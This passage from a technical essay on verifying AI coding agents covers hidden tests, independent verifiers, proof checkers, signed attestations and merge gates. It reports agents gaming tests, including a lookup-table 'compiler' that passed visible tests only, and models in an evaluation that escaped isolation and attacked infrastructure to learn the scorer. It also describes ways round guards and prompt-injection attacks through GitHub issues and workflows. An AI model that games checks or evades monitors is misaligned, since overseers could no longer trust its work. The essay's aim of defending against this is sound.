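Nearly all the agents had nearly perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size is a crude predictor of the gap, with an R² of only 0.21.

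In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that directed Codex had earlier obtained a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It discarded the real compiler because the lookup table passed more of the visible tests. An orchestrator that runs many attempts and keeps the one that passes the most tests can make the same choice, even if nearly all the attempts are genuine.

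Such deliberate cheating was rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each feature separately, without a shared way to track columns and tables. Zhao and colleagues count all of this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent improves its score without achieving the goal. Much of it looks to me like unfinished engineering. A merge gate should reject the program either way, but an honest executor may do better if it sees more tests. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25.

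Human supervision doesn't remove the gap. A separate C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under continuous human supervision passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It compiled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones. Nobody had noticed because the large test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs.

SpecBench tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, all of which now have successors. Among these, stronger models had smaller gaps. In Sion and April's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every hidden test, but it was building small services, where SpecBench would also predict a small gap.

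### Writing tests before seeing the code

In Sion and April's framework, the executor's own tests never count as evidence by themselves. Before anyone writes code, the team agrees on a Verification Contract, which lists what the change must guarantee and what evidence would support each guarantee. An agent can draft the contract, but a person approves it.

Verification has two phases. In Phase A, the verifier receives the specification, the contract and the program's public interface (the requests it accepts and the replies it gives). It doesn't see the code or the executor's tests or reasoning. It writes its tests and freezes them. In Phase B, the verifier can read the code but can't change it or the frozen tests, and it adds tests for risks that the code reveals.

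For case A, the contract might require that one purchase key from one customer never lead to more than one charge. A verifier that hasn't seen any session code has no particular reason to limit its tests to one session. It might repeat a charge request after a lost reply, after a fresh login and from a second phone. It could also send the same key from two customers and expect two charges, because a fix that refuses the second customer would also be wrong.

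The test with the fresh login fails, so the verifier sends the executor a counterexample: a charge, a logout, a login and a repeat of the same charge produced two payments, which violates the guarantee. The verifier doesn't send the test itself or suggest a fix, so the executor has to work out that it should store the keys with the customer's account. When the executor submits a new version, the verifier reruns all the frozen tests. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds.

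The verifier has good reason to withhold both the tests and the fix. An executor with the full test suite can start optimising for it, and a verifier that repairs code becomes a second executor, leaving no one independent to check the repair. Even with only a counterexample, an executor could add a special case for its exact key and sequence of logins. The verifier can guard against this with property-based tests, which generate many new inputs and check that a rule holds for each. The special case won't help when the next run uses other keys and sequences.

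Returning a counterexample doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extend existing software step by step and told them which requirements they had failed. Only 15.4% of the failed steps became fully correct within two more attempts. Even when an agent fixed the reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Some of these other faults were new, so the verifier has to rerun everything, not just the test that failed. These rates may not apply to the payment fix, which is a smaller task, and Sion and April's counterexamples may be more precise than the study's failure reports.

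The verifier can still misread "retry" in the same way as the executor. Sion and April therefore tell the verifier to list ambiguities as open questions, so that someone can ask what "retry" means before any code is written.

Tests of charging behaviour won't detect the malicious package in case B, so the contract would need a separate guarantee, for example that the service contacts only listed addresses. Freezing the Phase A tests also limits the damage if a comment in the code steers the verifier in Phase B, provided that permissions, and not just the verifier's prompt, enforce the freeze.

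### Testing the tests with mutants

A test suite can pass while checking almost nothing. Counting the lines of code it runs can't rule this out, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults deliberately added to the code.

A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. In the payment service, one mutant might skip the step that records a charged key, and another might reverse the condition that recognises a repeated key. The tool runs the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant; otherwise, the mutant has survived. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original program. Those are difficult to recognise, so the score is partly an estimate.

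Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. If the tests pass on a program that never records keys, they can't be checking for repeated charges. In Phase B, the verifier receives some of these mutants and writes tests to kill them. Mutation testing needs the finished code, so it can't replace the tests from Phase A.

Tests with a high mutation score can still miss an important fault. In Sion and April's experiment, the executor's own tests had a median mutation score of 95.2% but never caught a fault that tied the purchase keys to the login session. Standard mutants are small mechanical edits, so a team may have to write mutants by hand to represent faults like this one, which come from a plausible misunderstanding.

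*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote a program to read mathematical problems, along with tests that the program passed. A reviewer then introduced 18 targeted mutants, or deliberate faults, and the tests missed 15 of them. Three of the missed faults could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents needed 101 new tests to catch all 18.

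### What the framework achieved in an experiment

Sion and April registered their plan in advance and tested the two phases on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first service themselves and had models from other companies write the other two. The services had 46 seeded faults between them. Each fault was a small change to a correct reference program, and the changed program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

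Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers that had not seen its conversation then wrote their own tests. Most of the verifiers also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one used GPT-5.5. The table shows the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected, averaged over the services, and how often a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked the program.

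| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor | 85.1% | 0 | none |
| Same model, before seeing the code | 90.6% | 13 (6 after rescoring) | 67,000 |
| Same model, with the code in view | 93.7% | 11 (6 after rescoring) | 76,000 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 (8 after rescoring) | 126,000 |
| Another provider's model, both phases | 85.1% | 4 (0 after rescoring) | 70,000 |

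Companies meter the use of their models in tokens, which are word fragments. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 tokens to check each service, on top of those used to build the service.

The two-phase verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the executor's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). The benefit varied by service. On bookings, the detection rate rose from 84.7% to 100%, while on equipment loans both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

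Two of the seeded faults resemble case A. One tied purchase keys to the login session instead of the customer, and the other did the same with the markers that track a user's place in a long list. Over five runs, the executor's tests never caught either fault, while a fresh two-phase verifier caught them in 6 of 10 chances. The verifier missed the other four even though the specification stated outright that purchase keys belong to the customer, which made this an easier problem than case A.

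The main argument for writing tests before seeing the code is that wrong code can mislead the person or model testing it. The study did not test this, because every program the executor built was correct and so no verifier faced code based on a misreading. Under these conditions, the verifier that saw the code from the start detected slightly more faults than the one that never saw it. The study does support Phase A in another way, because the verifier raised at least one open question during that phase in 91% of runs, including some about points that Sion and April had deliberately left vague. The verifier that started with the code never raised those points.

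Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the poor result for the other provider's model doesn't settle whether mixing providers helps. GPT-5.5 may be a weaker tester than Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a more cautious one. Its tests blocked far fewer correct programs.

A few bad tests can block many programs. Many of the blocks here came from a defect in the test software, which called every test without the inputs that some tests needed. Those tests failed on every program, including the correct reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had looked invalid. The executor exposed it by rejecting some counterexamples and explaining that the tests had crashed before checking anything. Test software should report such crashes separately, so that nobody mistakes them for faults in the program.

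Even after rescoring, the two-phase verifier blocked more than half of the correct programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to stop a merge, and a suite of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, has about a 50% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). Some of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode. A team with no reference program to compare against needs another way to decide whether a disputed test is wrong, and the executor's objections are a useful place to start. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it doesn't show how often the gate would stop one.

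The contract also remains untested. Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly and didn't have anyone write or approve a contract.

### Accepting a proof without trusting whoever wrote it

Tests cover only the cases somebody runs, while a proof can cover every case at once, such as every sequence of logins and repeated charges. Tools called program verifiers translate a question like "can any sequence of requests charge one key twice?" into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

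If the solver finds such values, they describe a sequence of requests that causes a double charge, and anyone can try it. If the solver reports that no such values exist, the team has no example to test and must trust the solver, a large program that may have bugs, unless it also supplies a certificate. A certificate is a list of reasoning steps that a small program, the checker, can follow and accept or reject.

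Philipp gives a tiny example. Suppose that *x* and *y* are each true or false, and that all four of these statements must hold:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The first step in the certificate is the claim that *x* must be true, based on statements 1 and 2. The checker assumes that *x* is false. Statement 1 then requires *y* to be true and statement 2 requires it to be false, so the step is valid. The next step is the claim that the first step and statements 3 and 4 lead to a contradiction. With *x* true, statement 3 requires *y* to be true and statement 4 requires it to be false, so the four statements can't all hold.

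The checker only has to follow this argument, whereas the solver had to search for it. A real certificate can have millions of steps, but the checker stays simple because each step lists the earlier steps it relies on. Even if the solver or the agent running it is buggy or hostile, a bad certificate will fail the check. A correct checker won't accept a false answer, though it will sometimes reject a good one that comes with a faulty certificate.

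Checkers have bugs too. Philipp found an existing checker that accepted "proofs" that a set of statements was contradictory when it wasn't. His remedy is to prove the checkers correct. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and all the proofs, and built two separate checkers for nearly every certificate format. People reviewed the specifications, which state what the checkers must do, but not the code or the proofs.

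The checkers certified all 3,726 answers the solver z3 gave while verifying 20 Rust packages. Certifying them took about as long as the verification itself. The sample was favourable, because the packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves. He makes no claim about how much other code the method would cover.

Verification still requires trusting the core of the proof software, the compilers, the first stages of the program verifier, the programs that read the input, and the few lines that print the verdict. The specification matters most, since no tool can check whether it matches what people meant. If it only requires that a key is never charged twice within one login session, the code in case A satisfies it, and a correct checker will accept a valid proof that the fix is correct.

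In Philipp's own project, a specification of the program verifier's internal language went through six reviews. Four found serious problems, including one that allowed a false claim to pass as proved. The automatic checks had reported full success every time. In another case, a solver ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one it had received. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself and confirm that the certificate refers to it.

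Proof therefore helps most where a team can state a requirement precisely, such as a rule about who may read a document, and helps less with a vague bug report.

### Keeping the tests and the scoring out of reach

Philipp also attacked his own system with planted faults and false proofs. The checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary software around them had six gaps. A guard stopped agents from changing a specification with their editing tools but not with a shell command. One altered checker printed "verified" for a proof it had rejected. He fixed these gaps, but the guards still ran under the agents' own user account, so an agent could have rewritten them. The verifier needs its own account on a separate machine that the executor can't log in to.

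The verifier's tests need similar protection. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating on the impossible tasks fell nearly to zero. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test. Hiding all the tests also lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks. The executor should therefore see some tests, while the verifier keeps others hidden. Having another model watch for cheating is a weaker substitute. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% in large repositories.

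Secret information may still be available elsewhere after the file containing it is removed. Many of the shortcuts that Luo and colleagues found involved the repository's history, where agents could look up the official solution. In one repair, they blocked the route an agent had used and replayed its commands to confirm that they no longer worked, but the same information was still available by another route. They therefore also give the repaired task to fresh agents and examine any new passes. Hidden tests could leak similarly through old commits, CI logs or shared caches. Before relying on the tests, a team can check for leaks by asking an agent to find them.

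The program under test may be hostile, and if it shares a process with the tests, it can change their results, for example by returning an object that compares equal to anything. It is safer to run the payment service in its own sandbox and have a separate program send it requests, read the resulting charges, and check whether they are correct. In case B, this also keeps the attacker's package away from the code that records the result. Signing the result, which the next section covers, can't help if the package has already changed it.

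In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms this. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

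Capable agents may attack the scoring code, or attack other systems to learn how it works. The verifier should fetch the proposed code itself, run it with credentials that the executor has never held, and accept no connections from the executor's sandbox. Keeping the scoring code in a different folder, or on another machine that the executor can reach over the network, is not enough.

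## Attestations and the merge gate: tying evidence to the exact change

Suppose the executor in the payment example corrects its fix by storing the charged keys with the customer's account. The verifier's tests pass, including the retry after a fresh login, and the reviewer approves the change. An hour later the executor pushes another commit to the same pull request, adding the attacker's package. The page still shows passing tests and an approval, but neither the verifier nor the reviewer has checked the code that the gate would now merge.

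*Source integrity threats*, part of the industry guidelines for protecting software on its way to users known as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), lists changing code after review among the ways to evade code review. Late changes also happen without an attacker. For example, when asked for changes to a pull request, Copilot now pushes them to that pull request instead of opening a second one on top of it, as it used to, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026).

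A test result or an approval is useful to the merge gate only if it identifies the code it concerns and the party that produced it. An attestation identifies both because it is a signed statement by a named party about an artifact identified by its digest.

### Digests, signatures and the in-toto statement

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from content. Changing one character gives a completely different digest. With a modern algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest, so two copies with the same digest are almost certainly identical.

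Git names each commit by a 40-character digest. The digest covers the files, description, author's name, date and previous commit's digest, so it fixes the whole history up to that point. But it doesn't show who wrote the commit. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* (ramimac.me) demonstrates that the author's name and email are free text, so anyone can create a commit in the name of a well-known chief executive.

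A digital signature can show who vouches for something. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message.

in-toto is an open-source project that defines a common format for attestations. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists the artifacts and their digests, a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim itself. A simplified statement about the payment fix might look like this:

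```
subject:         payment service, files with digest 7c1e...
predicate type:  test result
predicate:       result:    passed
                 tests:     frozen charging tests, digest 51aa...
                 settings:  digest e08b...
```

The predicate includes digests of the tests and their settings because "passed" could otherwise refer to an earlier set of tests or an empty one.

The signature goes in an envelope around the statement. According to the documentation for DevGuard, a software security tool, the envelope establishes who wrote the contents and that nobody has altered them. It doesn't establish that the contents are true. If the verifier's machine records a failed test as a pass, the false result will still carry a valid signature from the verifier's key.

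### The gate's check, step by step

The gate needs a policy that lists the public keys it accepts. For each key, the policy gives the role of its owner, the party that controls it and the types of statement it may sign. The policy also sets out what evidence a change needs. The gate can then handle each proposed change as follows:

1. Merge the change into a scratch copy of the protected branch and compute the digest *d* of the resulting files.
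2. Collect the attestations that accompany the change.
3. Check each signature against the accepted keys, and discard any attestation without a valid one.
4. Discard any attestation whose subject does not include *d*.
5. Look up each signer's role, and discard any statement that the role may not sign.
6. Look up the party behind each remaining signer. Discard approvals and test results from any party that contributed to the change, and count two signatures from one party as one.
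7. Compare the remaining statements with the policy, including the required tests, their results and the number of approvals.
8. If nothing is missing, merge exactly the files with digest *d*. Otherwise, refuse.

The gate computes *d* itself because anyone who can edit a pull request could write a false digest in it. For step 6, it should identify contributors by the accounts that pushed the commits, since a commit's author field can contain any name. If someone else's change reaches the protected branch between steps 1 and 8, the gate has to start again.

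An attacker who deletes attestations can only block a change, because the gate admits nothing without positive evidence. But if a rejection is supposed to stand until the code changes, an executor that delivers its own evidence could evade the rejection by leaving it out. The gate must therefore keep its own record of rejections.

These are some results for the payment fix:

| What the gate receives | Result |
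|---|---|
| The corrected fix, digest 7c1e, with the verifier's test result and the reviewer's approval for 7c1e | Merged |
| The same statements after another commit adds the package and changes the digest to b902 | Refused at step 4, because neither statement concerns b902 |
| A test result for b902, signed with the executor's key | Refused at step 5, because an executor may not sign test results |
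| The verifier's old statement, with 7c1e changed to b902 | Refused at step 3, because the signature no longer matches |
| An approval of b902 from a second account that the executor's operator controls | Refused at step 6, but only if the policy links the two accounts |
| New statements for b902 from a reviewer and a verifier that both missed the package | Merged |

The gate can reject the late commit without any information about the package. It can also reject the executor's test result, even if the tests passed, because it accepts that evidence only from the verifier. This protection fails if the executor can read the verifier's key, because the executor can then sign as the verifier and the gate will accept the result.

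Computing the digest after merging also catches changes that work alone but fail together. For example, a colleague might change how the service identifies customers while the payment fix is still under review. The drawback is that every merge changes *d* for all the other open pull requests and invalidates their evidence. Rerunning tests usually takes little effort, but reading the code again takes more, and the SLSA threat list includes the question of how projects should deal with the lost productivity. One compromise is to require test results for the merged files but accept approvals of the proposed commit, though reviewers then might not see how a colleague's change affects the one they approved.

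An approval should also name the branch it is for. A reviewer might accept code for a demonstration branch, where charges go to a test system, even though the same code would be dangerous in the real service.

### From the merged code to the product

The merge gate controls what enters the protected branch, but customers use the product that a build service makes from that branch. Build provenance is an attestation that links the product to the branch. Its subject is the finished product, and its predicate records which source code, build instructions and build service produced it.

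Before publishing the payment service, the release service can compute the product's digest and find the provenance for that digest. It then checks that the build service signed the provenance and that the source commit passed the merge gate. If somebody replaces the product after the build, its digest won't match the one in the provenance, and a product built from another branch will have provenance that contains the wrong commit.

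SLSA gives real cases in which this would have helped. At CodeCov, a testing company, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded the company's software. Provenance would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Ordinary provenance offers less protection against this, because an attacker who controls the build might also control the key that signs the provenance.

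SLSA therefore has three levels for builds. Legit Security, a security company, says the third requires the build service to generate provenance independently of the build steps and sign it with a key those steps can't access. In case B, the attacker's package might run its installation script during the build. At level 3, the script could still alter the product, but it shouldn't be able to forge the record of where the product came from.

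That record would be accurate even though the product is malicious, because the build service used the approved commit and that commit included the package. SLSA doesn't assess code quality, and a product's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of the packages inside it. A team can also check those packages' provenance, but this helps little if the attacker put the malicious code in the package's source and then built it normally.

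SLSA recommends establishing trust in a few platforms and automatically checking every product they make. For example, an engineer examines the build service once, and software then checks the service's signature on each build. A team could instead try to configure its systems so that only the gate can merge and only the release service can publish, and then assume that every product went through both. SLSA advises against relying on such inferences because configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

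### What the source levels require

Build provenance can identify the commit but can't show whether anyone reviewed it. SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a source track to cover the steps before the build (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, with attestations made at the time of each change. At level 3, the code host must also enforce the organisation's chosen rules continuously, such as running tests before a merge. Level 4 requires two people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

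The continuity requirement would matter at the fintech startup described earlier, where agent sessions switched branch protection off and on for individual merges. Under SLSA, code that enters the branch while a rule is off breaks that rule's continuity, and the organisation can claim continuity again only from a later revision. Anyone who checks the attestations can therefore see how far back the rule has applied without a break, as well as whether it is on today.

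The code host can issue a signed summary stating the level that a revision meets, so a customer doesn't have to examine all the underlying evidence. Version 1.2 defines level 4, but its list of permitted values for this summary ends at level 3, probably by mistake. An organisation can add claims to the summary if a prefix marks them as its own. For example, it could state that a human read every change to the payment code, though that claim would be only as reliable as the control behind it.

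### Who counts as a second party

At level 4, SLSA requires two "trusted persons" to agree to the final version of a change. Either one uploads the change and the other reviews it, or both review it. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count toward the two.

This can have odd results. If a cloud agent uploads the payment fix from its own account, two people have to review it. If a developer runs the same agent on a laptop and uploads the result, the developer counts as one of the two, so only one colleague has to review it, even if the developer hasn't read any of the code.

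Organisations can also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule, meaning automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside packages. A dependency update can bring in a malicious package, as in case B, so exempting a dependency bot could let one through without two people having seen it.

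A coding agent might meet this definition as worded and still be unsafe to exempt. A stranger who plants an instruction in a bug report can change what the agent does without changing its identity or code. The requirement works better for a conventional program, whose behaviour depends less on the prose it reads. An earlier SLSA draft let an organisation authorise a trusted robot to "propose and/or approve" changes, but the version 1.2 definition no longer mentions approving.

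Two-party review was controversial within SLSA even without AI. SLSA contributors write in an account of their work on the draft that the community had put the requirement off because it couldn't agree on it. Companies often adopt the practice early, but a project with one maintainer may have no second person to ask. The contributors revived the requirement because, when they listed the threats, they found it was the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code. An earlier version had required approval by two people at level 3, but they put it at the highest level so that small projects could still reach the first three. They also suggested that reviewers concentrate on security rather than on things such as variable names.

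A lone maintainer may want to count an AI reviewer as the missing second person. SLSA doesn't allow this at level 4, but GitHub does if an administrator lets Copilot's approvals count. GitHub is stricter than SLSA about the developer who asked Copilot for the change. As noted earlier, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, whereas SLSA's two reviewers could include the person who requested the change. GitHub's rule treats the requester somewhat like an author, which makes sense when the requester's misunderstanding could have caused the fault.

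Software for card payments is also subject to PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces Requirement 6.2.3.1, which applies when a company manually reviews its own software before release. The reviewers must know about code review and secure coding, and none of them can be the original author. Management must also approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* adds that a person formally accountable for releases can count as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer.

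In its guidance on AI, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, advises against letting AI give management approval, because an AI system can't accept responsibility. AI can create, test and deploy software, but the whole process shouldn't run without a human. The Council allows AI to inform a human's decision. Depending on the risk, the person might approve each action or give blanket approval in advance. A blanket approval of all the agent's patches would satisfy some of this guidance with very little review.

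Suppose Copilot's cloud agent writes and uploads the payment fix at a developer's request, and the repository requires one approval. The three sets of rules then give different answers:

| Who approves the fix | SLSA source level 4 | GitHub, with Copilot approvals on | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's reviewer | Not enough | Possibly enough | Not enough |
| The developer who requested it | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough without management |
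| That developer and Copilot's reviewer | Not enough | Possibly enough | Not enough without management |
| That developer and a colleague | Enough | Enough | Not enough without management |

The GitHub answers are uncertain where they depend on whether Copilot may approve its own agent's work.

None of these rules can identify who controls an account from its name. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* lists the threat of someone reviewing their own change through a "sock puppet" account. The gate's policy therefore has to link accounts to parties using outside information, such as employment records and lists of who can use each agent's credentials. If one orchestrator holds both the executor's key and the reviewer's key, the policy should treat the executor and reviewer as one party.

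### Who can change the gate

Anyone who can edit the gate's policy can get around all of these checks. An agent with that permission could reduce the number of required approvals to zero. It could also add its own key to the list of reviewers, which is harder to notice because every later merge would appear properly approved. The gate should therefore take its policy from settings that pull requests can't change, and never from the branch under review. SLSA's source track defines an administrator as a human.

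The right to dismiss reviews also needs to be restricted. If a reviewer objects to the package in case B and the executor can dismiss the objection, the executor needs only one other reviewer to approve. The gate can withdraw old approvals automatically when the code changes, so nobody needs a general right to dismiss reviews for that purpose.

CI workflow files define what the build and test service does, and they usually sit in the same repository as the code. An executor could edit the workflow so that the test job does nothing and reports success, and the report would still come from the real CI service with a valid signature. To prevent this, CI can take the workflow for required tests from the protected branch, and the attestation can include the workflow's digest for the gate to check in step 7.

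Workflows may also have access to passwords and keys. According to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows don't run on its changes until a person clicks a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results faster. GitHub tells people to check changes to workflow files especially carefully before clicking. This check needs to happen before the tests run because a malicious workflow could copy a key before the merge gate examines the change.

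Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on the companies that make the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, instructions planted in a GitHub issue let the researchers run code and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's models. They also found that an attacker could take lasting control of an agent by changing workflow files that the agent had permission to write.

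Some teams need an emergency bypass, for example to merge an urgent fix when customers are being charged twice and the test service is down. They can make the bypass require two people and have the gate record the merge as a bypass, so that nobody later mistakes it for a normal one. SLSA similarly recommends that erasing content from a repository's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and it permits such erasure only for legal or privacy reasons.

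### What valid signatures leave open

In case A, the customer would pay twice if the verifier and the reviewer shared the executor's misreading, even if all the signatures were genuine and all the digests correct.

A signed approval also doesn't show that anyone read the change. The approval script at the fintech startup would have passed the gate's digest check, because it approved exact versions. A code host could attest how long a reviewer had each file open. That might expose approvals that take two seconds, but a script could get around it by keeping the files open longer.

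Even so, attestations help after something goes wrong. If the double charges continue, the team can find out which tests ran and who approved the change. It can then search for other changes that relied on the same tests or reviewer.

### Attesting the agent and its machine

An in-toto predicate can contain any kind of claim, so a statement can describe an agent's run as well as the code the agent produced. SLSA leaves the format of source provenance to each code host. Its examples include code reviews and test results, but no record of an agent's run. In its guidance, the PCI Council asks companies to log enough to audit an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible, and such a log could form part of an attestation.

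An attestation of this kind could cover the agent's model, instructions and tool calls, as well as the software on its machine. How much a signature establishes depends on who makes it:

| What the statement covers | Who signs it | What the signature establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool calls | The program that runs the agent | This program vouches for this record | The program may have left things out |
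| The model that produced a reply | The model's supplier | The supplier claims to have used this model | Customers can't inspect a model that runs on the supplier's machines |
| The software on the agent's machine | A key built into the processor | A genuine processor measured this software | The software may have flaws, or may obey a planted instruction |

An agent shouldn't sign its own record of tool calls. If it can use the signing key, an attacker who manipulates it can have it sign a record that leaves out the installation of a malicious package. The program that carries out the tool calls is a better signer, provided it runs outside the agent's sandbox.

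The last row of the table describes hardware attestation. As the machine starts, the processor or a separate security chip computes digests of the software the machine loads. A checker then sends the machine a random number. The processor or chip signs the number together with the digests, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the checker compares the digests with the expected values. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an answer recorded before the machine was compromised.

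This could show that the verifier ran the approved test software in an approved sandbox, even on a machine the team doesn't own. But the team would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody with physical access to the machine might be able to extract the key. The digests also describe the software only as it was when the chip measured it. If a planted instruction steers the agent later, the approved software is still running, so the attestation may stay the same.

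Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, where an executor may be able to edit them. To guard against this, the reviewer's attestation could include a digest of the instructions it used. The gate could then compare that digest with the digest of the version on the protected branch and refuse the approval if they differed. The program that loaded the instructions would have to attest to the digest, and in Copilot's case that program is GitHub's.

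### Plugin4Shell: a digest that nobody checked

A record of an agent's run might also list its plugins, which are add-ons that give it new abilities. On 17 September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR published details of a flaw that could have made such a list false. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the same design error in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

These agents install plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's owner from replacing reviewed code with something malicious, a marketplace can "pin" the plugin to the digest of the reviewed commit. The agent then asks git for that commit. AIR found that none of the four agents checked whether the code they received was the code they had requested.

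Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* how an attacker could exploit this. Git allows a branch to have the same name as a commit's digest, and when a name matches both, git chooses the branch. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can name a branch after the pinned digest, put malicious code on it and make it the default branch. The agent requests the reviewed commit, receives the attacker's branch and reports that it has installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then selected it by the name FETCH_HEAD, which an attacker could also give to a branch.

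The victim doesn't have to click on anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When the marketplace pins a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step and can install the attacker's code in place of a plugin that has worked for months. Plugins have the agent's permissions, so if the agent has all of a developer's access, the attacker does too.

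The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, but AIR argues that this isn't much of an obstacle. In earlier research, it counted 925 skills (a kind of agent add-on) that had been hijacked from their maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in showing that the danger is large.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but the underlying confusion between branch names and commit hashes is older. Rapid7 lists a 2022 flaw in GitLab, another code host, that let users import projects with branch names of 40 hexadecimal characters. An attacker could have used such names against anyone who had pinned a particular commit.

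The fix takes one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent checks which commit it received and stops if it differs from the pinned commit. The merge gate needs the same precaution, so it computes the digest from the files themselves.

A matching digest still doesn't show that a commit came from the right place. On GitHub, forks share storage with the original repository, so a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork can be available at the original's address. *H3-2025-0008*, an entry in the security company Horizon3.ai's documentation, warns that an automated workflow could fetch and run a malicious commit this way. A workflow should therefore also confirm that the commit belongs to the original repository's protected branch.

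AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and informed the four companies in June. Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 include fixes, but Microsoft had released none for Copilot when AIR published its report. GitHub responded that its platform blocks branch names that imitate digests, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, and Bitbucket and private git servers allow such names. Copilot users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub. That doesn't protect users of Gemini CLI, which Google is retiring without a fix.

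## The human approver: what people should decide and how often

A merge gate can require a person's approval, but it can't detect whether that person thought about the change first. Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it, so a team has to choose which decisions are worth a person's attention.

### Four points where a person can decide

A person can approve the specification before work starts, individual actions while the agent works, the finished change before it merges, or the release before customers receive it.

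| Approval point | What the person sees | Errors they can catch | What makes the load grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request, the agent's reading of it and the plan | A misunderstood or unwise task | More tasks |
| Individual action | One command, such as installing a package | Damage, before it happens | More steps in each task |
| Finished change | The diff, the test results and the review | Faulty code and unrequested edits | More changes, and larger ones |
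| Release | The merged changes, the test results and the plan for undoing them | Bad timing, changes that clash, no way back | More releases, and more changes in each |

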